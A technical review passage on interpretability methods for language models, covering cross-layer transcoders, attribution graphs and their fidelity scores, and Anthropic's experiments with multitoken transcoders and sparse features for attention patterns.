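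For a model with MLPs in $L$ layers, a CLT needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, while a set of per-layer transcoders needs $L$. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 153 decoders, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used the open-source library they describe in *CLT-Forge* to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. The model's activations on the 300 million training tokens would have filled about 20 terabytes, which compression reduced to about 4.

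### The full replacement model

The full replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstructions for all the MLP outputs. The attention layers run as usual, so they and the CLT's encoders take their input from a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have altered.

The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features. Its replacement model has the same top token as 18L on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts from a public text collection and kept only those for which 18L predicts the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes tokens that 18L gets wrong and easy tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often, so the 50% figure is not an estimate of top-1 agreement on ordinary text. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

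The same CLT looks much better when judged by reconstruction alone. Its normalised error averages about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token across all layers, or about five per layer. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and 235 active features. An average error of 11.5% is evidently enough to change the top token on half of these prompts.

### The local replacement model

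A model that so often predicts something else is a poor basis for explaining how the original arrived at a particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model once and record:

- the attention pattern of every head
- the number by which each normalisation step divides its input
- the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction, at every token position.

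For a given prompt, the local model holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed at their values in the original model. It also adds the differences between the MLP outputs and the CLT's reconstructions back as error nodes. It therefore matches the original model exactly on that prompt, however poor the CLT is.

The local model is useful because its features interact linearly. Fixing the attention weights and the normalisation divisors makes the heads and normalisation steps linear, as in the circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues. An MLP's output is a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by a feature's activation, plus a constant error vector. A feature's direct effect on a later feature therefore does not pass through an MLP.

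The only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature becomes active. Before that threshold, feature $t$ has a pre-activation $h_t$, which is the sum of the contributions of all earlier nodes. The contribution of feature $s$ is

$$w_{s\to t}=z_s\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}e_t^{\top}J^{(\ell)}d_s^{(\ell)}$$

Here $e_t$ is the encoder vector of the later feature $t$, and $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that the earlier feature $s$ writes to layer $\ell$. The matrix $J^{(\ell)}$ sums over all paths from layer $\ell$ to the input of feature $t$ through residual connections and the fixed attention heads. The sum stops at layer $\ell_t-1$ because anything written in layer $\ell_t$ or later arrives too late to affect feature $t$.

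Suppose a layer-3 feature has an activation of 2, and a layer-5 feature at the same position reads its output. The layer-3 feature writes a vector to layer 3 and to every later layer, but only the vectors for layers 3 and 4 affect the layer-5 feature's input. If their dot products with the layer-5 feature's encoder vector are 0.5 and 1.0, and no attention head is involved, the contribution is $2\times(0.5+1.0)=3$. If the token embedding contributes 1, another feature −1.5 and the error nodes 0.5, the pre-activation is 3. This is above the feature's threshold of 2, so the feature is active. Halving the layer-3 feature's activation lowers the pre-activation by exactly 1.5, as the linear calculation predicts. The new pre-activation of 1.5 is below the threshold, so the layer-5 feature's activation drops from 3 to zero.

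### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph collects these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens, and its edges are the values $w_{s\to t}$. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. One backward pass through the model, with the nonlinearities held constant, gives all the edges into a node. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

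Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and scale the edges so that those entering any node sum to 1. If $\hat A$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

$$B=\hat A+\hat A^2+\hat A^3+\dots=(I-\hat A)^{-1}-I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, two inputs that cancel each other out still count as influential.

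The researchers then read the graph and group similar features by hand. For example, 18L continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote the whole of "DAG". Several features on "Digital" respond to different spellings and contexts, but they play the same role on this prompt, so the researchers group them as one.

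Such grouping is often necessary because CLT features can be very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The features became more specific as the CLT grew. However, the grouping is subjective and makes it harder to check whether an explanation of one prompt applies to others.

### Interventions in the original model

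The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers test separately whether the original model works the same way. They change the activation of one or more features, calculate how this changes the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and run the original model with those outputs held at the new values. Attention patterns stay fixed at their original values.

In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the features for one word weakened the features for its initial. The features for "DA" became weaker whether the researchers suppressed "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph. In the graph for Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, some paths carry the approximate size of the sum and others carry its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the features for the 9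 gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

These experiments are a weaker test than they may seem. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph, because both are computed from the same decoder and encoder vectors. Only later effects, such as whether the second feature then changes a third, can really contradict the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

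They also switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the residual streams. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised error was already about 0.4. The differences grew with every further layer, and the sizes of the responses diverged badly, especially for larger CLTs. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as well. Their error was smaller one layer after the change, though for the largest ones it accumulated slightly faster after that. So the CLT's better reconstructions did not make it clearly more faithful to the original mechanism.

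### Replacement and completeness scores

Because every local replacement model matches its original exactly, a useful measure of fidelity has to reflect how much the model relies on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two such measures. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the token embeddings without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

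Take a graph in which the output receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature receives half of its input from a token embedding and half from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8\times0.5=0.40$. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, while the feature has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.5:

$$\frac{1\times0.8+0.8\times0.5}{1+0.8}\approx0.67$$

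The completeness score is higher because it gives credit for a step even if the path behind it ends in an error.

On one example prompt, 18L's largest CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. Ameisen and colleagues found that, averaged over 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change they made. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but these are hard to compare with 18L's scores because the models and prompts differ.

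Path length probably explains much of the difference between the two architectures. If every node receives 90% of its input from non-error nodes, the replacement score is 0.81 after two steps and 0.66 after four. On another example prompt, the average path length from input to output was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT can therefore score higher without any improvement at individual steps, and whether the higher score is justified depends on whether the steps it leaves out exist in the original model.

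In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. If the original model works this way, the CLT has the wrong mechanism. A toy model with a known Boolean circuit confirms that CLT training can favour shortcuts that skip intermediate steps.

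In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested whether CLTs outperform per-layer transcoders only because they have more parameters. On GPT-2 small, they gave the per-layer transcoders four times as many features per layer to roughly match the total parameter counts. CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores at the same L0, and they also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, but the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Per-layer transcoders are therefore a reasonable choice when memory is limited, because they can be trained one layer at a time.

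The same study found that replacement scores can disagree with other measures of fidelity. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones on GPT-2 but no better replacement scores. One likely reason is that the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers, which don't count toward the score. The researchers also fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders to match the original model's predictions with all of them in place. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the FVU hardly changed, but the graphs became slightly less complete, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

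Averages also hide prompts on which the method fails altogether. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals, that Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the source of the refusal-related features can't be traced.

### Cross-Layer TopK

Some of the remaining error comes from how a CLT distributes its active features among layers. With a JumpReLU CLT, training determines the distribution, but researchers can control the total number of active features only indirectly, through the penalty. TopK lets them set the number exactly, but the usual version gives every layer the same number. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned distribution with an exact total by ranking the features of all layers together. For each token, the method multiplies every feature's activation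 by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors and keeps the highest-scoring features, regardless of layer.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, with 32,768 features per layer. All four methods in their comparison are CLTs:

| How the CLT selects features | Active per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| One total per training batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
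| TopK, ten in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Selecting active features across layers instead of within them modestly raises the average replacement score on 100 prompts, from 0.577 to 0.617, and the completeness score, from 0.894 to 0.902, with 360 active features in both cases. The JumpReLU CLT has the worst reconstruction of the four but the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. After training, 41% of its features were dead, compared with about 3% for the TopK versions.

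The distribution of active features learned in training shows which MLPs are hard to reconstruct. With ten active features in every layer, the FVU is about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK uses up to 14 features per layer in the middle of the model and fewer than one on average in the last layer, where features from earlier layers can reconstruct much of the MLP's output. Compared with using ten features in every layer, this allocation improves reconstruction in the first 27 layers and worsens it in the last nine.

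Doubling the number of features lowers the FVU by only about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by only about 9%. If the trend continued beyond the sizes tested, halving the FVU would take roughly 75 times as many features.

### CLTs for images and proteins

The middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct in image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Both versions have 12 layers and process an image as a set of patches. The FVU was typically between 0.05 and 0.11. For the version with larger patches, it was at most 0.04 in the first and last layers but about 0.14 around layers 7 to 9.

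CLIP's classification accuracy held up when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the MLPs of later layers, or replaced every MLP but only for the extra token. Both are much easier tests than replacing every MLP for every token. The researchers also measured how much each layer's features contribute to each reconstruction. For image patches, most of a layer's reconstruction came from its own features, so the decoders to later layers probably add little there. For the extra token, the features of many layers contributed.

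In a protein model, the CLT's advantage over per-layer transcoders depends strongly on the task. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, used a six-layer version of ESM2, which reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They trained classifiers to recognise protein families from the output of its last MLP, then gave them the replacement's output instead. The average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.92 with the original model, 0.82 with the CLT and 0.50 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT was hardly better than per-layer transcoders at predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, with rank correlations of 0.50 for the original model, 0.41 for the CLT and 0.38 for per-layer transcoders.

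In both protein tests, Tsui and colleagues fixed the outputs of the attention heads at their values in the original model. When they computed attention from the reconstructed activations instead, performance fell substantially. The reported scores therefore measure how well the CLT replaces the MLPs when the attention outputs are correct.

### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

Attribution graphs, like the earlier transcoder circuits in GPT-2 small, include OV circuits but not QK circuits, so they do not show why a head attended where it did.

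Sometimes this omits the most important step. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that this prediction comes from the earlier token "Sally". Researchers already know that in small models an induction head, which looks for earlier occurrences of the current token, attends to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". The graph doesn't show this comparison, so researchers learn less about this behaviour from it than from older methods.

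The problem is worse when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but it does not show how Haiku identified the correct date. The researchers searched separately and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers in multiple-choice questions. Interventions confirmed that these features matter, but the researchers could only guess how they direct attention to the right option.

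The interventions also hold attention fixed, so they do not fill this gap. A feature whose only role is to change where a head attends will appear unimportant in both the graph and the experiment. This may affect the acronym example, where the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly through attention patterns.

Adding QK circuits to the graphs is difficult because an attention score depends on pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 possible interactions. Later work attributes attention scores to such pairs, but analysing one head at a time may mislead if a model spreads one attention function over several heads, a hypothesis called attention superposition. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that sparse dictionaries for attention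 layers, or replacements for the whole attention layer, could make these interactions easier to interpret.

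## Anthropic's trials with wide attention layers and multitoken transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described several attempts by Anthropic to break attention layers into sparse, interpretable parts in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025). They call the results preliminary and ask readers to treat them like remarks by a colleague at a lab meeting. The experiments cover one or two layers of an 18-layer model at a time, and many of the comparisons are based on looking through examples.

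The researchers wanted to know whether several heads share one attention function, whether the information a head moves is linked to where it attends, and how many dimensions a single function's QK and OV circuits need. They also asked whether functions span several layers and why heads attend where they do. They hoped their first method would answer most of these questions at once, but it did not work well, so they turned to narrower experiments.

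### Attention superposition

If attention superposition is real, a model has more attention functions than heads, so several heads share one function and one head contributes to several. The idea began with skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token A and the current token B together predict a token C. The "keep … in" and "keep … at" examples above are two skip-trigrams that a single head cannot handle without errors. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, researchers trained one-layer toy transformers on random tokens with extra skip-trigrams that conflict in this way. When there were more conflicting skip-trigrams than heads, the models encoded each skip-trigram in at least two heads.

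Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) offered a simpler explanation: two heads can model many of these skip-trigrams exactly. In the "keep" example, one head always attends to the current token and promotes its completion ("mind" after "in", "bay" after "at"). The other head attends to "keep" if it is present and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. Together, the heads promote the completion only when "keep" is present. Anthropic was no longer certain that superposition was the right description.

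A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is closer to the superposition of features. It has five attention functions, each with a fixed random OV matrix $W_i$ and, on every sample, a random attention pattern $A_i$. The target output is the sum of what the five functions write, followed by a ReLU. The model has to reproduce this output with two heads. It learns a mixing matrix $M$ and uses it to combine both the patterns and the OV matrices:

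$$\tilde A_h=\sum_{i=1}^{5}M_{hi}A_i,\qquad \tilde W_h=\sum_{i=1}^{5}M_{hi}W_i$$

Let $m_i$ be the vector of function $i$'s two mixing weights. Before the ReLU, the two heads write

$$\sum_{i,j}(m_i\cdot m_j)\sum_s A_{i,ts}\,W_j\,x_s$$

at position $t$. The terms with $i=j$ are the correct ones. Every other term applies one function's OV matrix at positions where a different function attends. If the five vectors formed a regular pentagon of length 1, these unwanted terms would have weights of 0.31 and −0.81, the same values as for five features in two dimensions.

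After training with sparse OV matrices, the five vectors formed an arrangement that strongly resembled those known from feature superposition. With dense OV matrices, the researchers usually saw no sign of superposition. Sparsity probably matters because a sparse matrix writes to only a few coordinates, so the unwanted terms seldom overlap with the correct ones.

This toy model has no QK circuits and instead takes attention patterns as inputs. Its mixed patterns can contain negative weights, which a softmax cannot produce. It therefore shows that two heads can hold five functions under favourable conditions, but not that heads in language models do so. Three years after Anthropic proposed the idea, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, still had no confirmed example from a language model, though they suspect that some attention functions span several heads.

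Luger and colleagues also explain why finding several functions in one head does not prove superposition. They found a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku that has three functions. It attends from a newline to the previous newline, which helps the model compute the line's width. It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". A head can write in many directions, so it can perform unrelated functions without help from other heads, whereas an MLP neuron writes only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

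### A wide attention layer

The most direct counterpart to a transcoder is a replacement attention layer with many more heads than the original. Anthropic mentioned this idea in January 2024 but was unsure then how to make such a layer sparse. Ideally, each head would perform one attention function.

Jermyn and colleagues encouraged this by penalising complicated heads. In some variants they also penalised attention patterns that were not sparse. After trying many penalties, they settled on a form that, summed over heads, is

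$$\sum_h\left(\lVert W_{QK}^{h}\rVert_*\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1$$

where $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, so a low nuclear norm favours a matrix of low rank.

The penalty should give unrelated skip-trigrams a head each but keep an induction function together in one head. Suppose, ignoring the softmax, that each skip-trigram needs one direction in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit, each with a singular value of 1. If one head handles four unrelated skip-trigrams, its QK and OV norms are both 4, and with $\beta=0.75$ the penalty is $16^{0.75}=8$. Four separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 4 in total, so splitting the skip-trigrams across heads lowers the penalty.

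Suppose an induction head uses four directions to match the current token with an earlier one and four to copy the token that came next. Its penalty is again 8. Any match can lead to any copy, so splitting it into heads with one direction in each circuit would take 16 heads and raise the total penalty to 16. In general, $n$ skip-trigrams have a penalty of $n^{2\beta}$ in one head and $n$ in separate heads, so $\beta$ must be above one half for separating them to lower the penalty. An induction function with $n$ matching and $m$ copying directions has a penalty of $(nm)^\beta$ in one head and $nm$ when split this way, so $\beta$ must be below 1 for keeping it in one head to lower the penalty.

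Nuclear norms take a lot of compute to calculate during training, so Jermyn and colleagues instead penalised the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (and likewise of $W_V$ and $W_O$), a known shortcut that leads to the same minima.

Some heads in the wide layer implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers' best guess is that they had not optimised the training well. They found it hard to scale the layer efficiently to large numbers of heads, and they had many loss functions and settings to choose from but no clear metric for comparing versions. They thought the approach could probably work but would not be easy, so they set it aside. The results don't show whether real attention layers divide into simple heads of this kind.

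### Multitoken transcoders

A multitoken transcoder (MTC) avoids much of this difficulty by taking the attention patterns from the original model. It learns only what information to move and which mixture of the existing patterns should move it. In simplified form, without layer normalisation, it has three steps:

$$z_{s,i}=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x_s+b_i)$$

$$P^{(i)}=c_{i,0}\,I+\sum_h c_{i,h}\,A^{h}$$

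$$\hat y_t=\sum_i\Big(\sum_{s\le t}P^{(i)}_{t,s}\,z_{s,i}\Big)\,d_i$$

An encoder computes the activation of each feature $i$ at every source position $s$, much as in an SAE. The head loading vector $c_i$ combines the attention patterns $A^h$ of the original heads into one pattern for the feature, which moves the activations to the destination positions. The decoder then writes the feature's direction $d_i$ at each destination, scaled by the activation moved there. The identity matrix $I$ acts like an extra head that always attends to the current token, which lets the MTC imitate computation that stays at one position.

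The loadings are the same on every prompt and can be negative. Suppose one head always attends to the current token and another to the previous one, and a feature has loadings of 1 and −1 on them. If the feature's source activations on four successive tokens are 0, 2, 2 and 0, the moved activations are 0, 2, 0 and −2, so the feature writes only where some property begins or ends. Jermyn and colleagues found many features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. They were not sure what these features do, but suggested that the features may resemble edge detectors in image models.

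An MTC can learn to predict either the attention layer's output or the residual stream after the whole layer. If it predicts the residual stream, a single feature can combine the effects of attention and the MLP, which might shorten circuits. The training loss is the squared error plus the usual penalty on activations and a much weaker penalty on negative inputs to the ReLU. The weaker penalty keeps features from dying. To save computation, the MTC moves only the $k$ features with the highest total activation over the context. This selection uses information from later tokens, which the original model doesn't have, but if $k$ is large enough, the extra information affects only early training.

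The researchers trained MTCs with 100,000 features on their 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s or the first break in repetitive code. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to reverse, and its output changes from positive to negative at the reversal. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and several had almost identical loadings. Other groups of features with similar loadings appeared to track the position in a sentence, predict delimiters or perform induction in code.

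When the target was the residual stream after the layer, many features attended only to the current token. Far fewer did so when the target was the attention output alone, but some remained, which suggests that attention heads also do some purely local computation.

### The single-head baseline

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs in which only one original head could carry each feature. These single-head MTCs usually needed two to four times the L0 to reach the same squared error. Their features also looked worse, with many attending between tokens that seemed unrelated or did not fit the feature's usual pattern.

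The researchers treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. An ordinary MTC can do anything that a single-head one can, so with good training it should never do worse, and the evidence lies in the size of the gap. A factor of two to four is substantial, but superposition is not the only possible cause. Several heads may contribute to the same output even though each is easy to understand on its own, and a single-head MTC would need a separate feature for each of them. Luger and colleagues do not count this as superposition. For example, they exclude the heads that jointly determine where Haiku breaks a line, because each one is interpretable alone.

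Mixing attention patterns may also help because individual heads are polysemantic. If a head attends for three unrelated reasons, subtracting another head's pattern could remove the cases irrelevant to a particular feature. The improvement would then come from separating functions within a head, even if no function was spread across several heads. The baseline experiment still shows that the individual head is a poor unit for describing a layer's output with rank-1 features.

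### Coupling between QK and OV circuits

A multitoken transcoder (MTC) feature specifies both what information moves and which attention patterns move it. This design makes sense only if the two depend on each other in the original model. If they were independent, it would be simpler to find features with an ordinary SAE and then study how the attention heads move them.

Jermyn and colleagues first compared MTC features with SAE features on the same text. For each SAE feature, they used the head that moved it most in that context. Choosing the head by context favours the SAE, because an MTC's loadings cannot change with context, but using only one head at a time favours the MTC. The MTC features looked somewhat cleaner, which they consider weak evidence that the QK and OV conditions are linked.

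They then trained an encoder with two decoders. One decoder reconstructed the encoder's input, as in an SAE, and the encoder learned its features only from this task. The other decoder predicted the layer's output by moving the same features through single heads. These features were much harder to interpret than those of single-head MTCs with their own encoders, and often attended very broadly or responded to several unrelated things. At very low L0, where errors were high in any case, this hybrid had somewhat lower error than the single-head MTCs. Elsewhere it was no better or substantially worse.

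Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the conditions are probably coupled. However, the second comparison would likely favour the MTC even if they were not coupled. The residual stream contains a lot of information that a given attention layer never moves, and an SAE has to use features to represent all of it. An encoder that learns from the layer's output can ignore that information. Part of the MTC's advantage may therefore come from selecting the relevant information, regardless of which patterns the heads use to move it.

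### Clusters and the dimension of OV circuits

Each MTC feature writes one direction, so it has an OV circuit of rank 1. An induction function that can copy any word would need many such features, all with the same attention pattern, while a skip-trigram would need only one. The researchers therefore expected that grouping features by their head loadings would produce many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying.

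Jermyn and colleagues used k-means, which divides points into a chosen number $k$ of clusters, and varied $k$ over several orders of magnitude. The cluster sizes always followed a smooth power law, with many small clusters, progressively fewer large ones, and no gap at any size. The researchers infer that attention functions may form a continuum, from those that move one piece of information to those that copy large parts of the residual stream.

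The number of features in a cluster is only a rough guide to the number of dimensions. Sparse dictionaries usually contain more features than dimensions, and they may divide common material into finer pieces than rare material. But if there are functions of every size, rank-1 features are the wrong unit for many of them. Luger and colleagues make this criticism of MTCs, attention-output SAEs and low-rank sparse attention, which learns new attention patterns but also has rank-1 OV circuits. All three divide copying into many small features, although copying may be easier to understand as one function.

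### Value vectors from two layers

The power law could also have been an artefact of studying one layer at a time. If several layers share a function, an MTC trained on one of them captures only part of it. Jermyn and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on value vectors, the vectors $W_Vx_s$ that heads compute at each source position before attention combines them. The SAEs in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) instead take the heads' outputs, which already combine values from different positions.

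Anthropic's researchers trained one SAE on the values of all heads in layer 4, one on those in layer 10, and one on both layers together. These layers had the clearest induction heads. To compare the two single-layer SAEs with the joint one, they added the single-layer SAEs' L0s, then added their normalised errors and divided that sum by $\sqrt2$. The joint SAE had about half the L0 at the same normalised error, or a normalised error about 0.3 lower at the same L0. Clustering the joint SAE's features by how strongly they wrote to each head again produced a power law.

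Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature written before layer 4 may still be present at layer 10, and heads in both layers can then read it. Such a feature adds one to the L0 of the joint SAE but two to the combined L0 of separate SAEs. This alone could halve the L0, even if the heads in the two layers used the information for unrelated purposes.

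The comparison may also depend on the error formula, which combines two single-layer errors of 0.3 into 0.42, although their average is 0.3. This favours the joint SAE unless the normalisation of the joint error makes up for it.

Given these results, Jermyn and colleagues considered extending MTCs across layers, so that one set of features could replace both the CLT and the attention-output SAEs in attribution graphs. Three months later, Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) instead used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Kamath and colleagues needed every connection between positions in a graph to pass through heads in only one layer, so that they could identify the heads responsible. They also tried MTCs and attention-output SAEs, but in both cases errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer, and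 error nodes came to dominate the graphs. Residual-stream SAEs reduced the errors but gave up the linear effects between features that transcoders provide for MLPs.

### Sparse features for attention patterns

MTCs and value-vector SAEs cannot explain why a head attends to one position and not another, because both use the original model's QK circuits. Jermyn and colleagues considered this the main remaining problem and tried to solve it with a method they call QK diagonalisation.

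The attention score of one head is the dot product of a query vector $q_t$ and a key vector $k_s$. The method replaces it with a sum over learned QK features:

$$q_t\cdot k_s\;\approx\;\sum_i f_i(q_t)\,g_i(k_s)$$

One encoder computes the query activations $f_i$, and another computes the key activations $g_i$. Query feature $i$ interacts only with key feature $i$, so 100 query and 100 key features have 100 interactions instead of 10,000. In a rank-1 feature, $f_i$ and $g_i$ are single numbers, and the feature contributes their product to the attention score. In a feature of higher rank, both are vectors, and the feature contributes their dot product. The model adds up these contributions and applies the softmax to get an attention pattern. The loss penalises both the activations and the difference between this pattern and the original.

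A low error is easy to achieve if L0 is high, because the original dot product is already a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ terms, one for each coordinate of the query and key, that reproduces the attention pattern exactly. Sparse features are helpful only if far fewer than $d_{\text{head}}$ of them are active. Jermyn and colleagues had trouble finding any version with rank-1 features that reached a normalised squared error of about 0.25 with L0 well below $d_{\text{head}}$.

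In almost every version, roughly a thousand induction features produced nearly all of the effect. Many were interpretable and more general than simple token matching. They matched, for example, surnames, words for directions, or syllables in words beginning with C or K. Adding more features did not reduce the error. In experiments on one head, the extra features stopped activating or activated extremely rarely. In experiments on all heads of a layer, they stayed active but cancelled one another, with half raising scores and half lowering them.

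Induction suits rank-1 features because only a few possible matches are relevant on any token. A feature that matches surnames can stay inactive everywhere else, so the layer can have many features and still have a low L0. A head that compares two positions along many dimensions at once can't be described by a few rank-1 features. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that this is why the method failed and that no reasonable number of rank-1 features can reproduce these patterns. But they had not ruled out poor training, and they went on to try features of higher rank.

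In 2024, a group working on GPT-2 small had obtained better results by letting any query feature interact with any key feature. For each of layers 2, 6 and 10, they trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features, one to compute queries from the residual stream and one to compute keys from it. Their main goal was to match the attention pattern rather than the query and key vectors, because much of the variation in those vectors affects only scores that the softmax reduces to almost zero, and reproducing it would waste features.

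Over the layer's 12 heads, the two dictionaries allow about 69 million interactions. In a second stage of training, a mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. Only 14 to 20 features per dictionary were active at a time, and the reconstructed patterns were close to the originals. Putting the reconstructed patterns into the model eliminated nearly all of the extra loss it had without the correct patterns.

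These figures make the interactions look sparser than they are. Between 80% and 95% of the features had died, and most of the removed interactions involved at least one dead feature. Among live features, the mask removed only 80–90% of the interactions. With 14 to 20 active features on each side, there are 196 to 400 possible pairs. If the mask removes the same share of these, about 20 to 80 would remain for one head and one pair of positions, compared with the head's 64 dimensions. The loss test is also fairly easy to pass, because removing attention patterns harms the model less than removing other components.

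The bilinear dictionaries suggest that a layer's attention patterns depend on relatively few features, but that each feature interacts with many others. The resulting QK circuits could still have high rank, so the dictionaries are consistent with the failure of QK diagonalisation.

Later studies also point to more than one dimension. Kamath and colleagues write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of SAE features, which splits the attention score into one term for every pair of features, plus bias and error terms. They applied this to a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary". "Mary" features interacted with features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with one another. The two groups did not interact strongly with each other, so the matrix of interactions has rank at least 2.

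The same analysis filled a gap in the earlier attribution graph for "Aunt Sally". The relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features of "Sally" from the key side of these heads, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. The method explains attention scores one position at a time, so it does not automatically show which competing positions lost attention through the softmax.

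He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found that their sparse attention heads performed much worse when they reduced the dimension of the QK circuits. They also take this as a possible sign that one attention function needs several dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives some reason to hope that the number of dimensions is small. It describes a way to isolate the part of the query and key spaces used for one property, and reports interpretable low-rank subspaces in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

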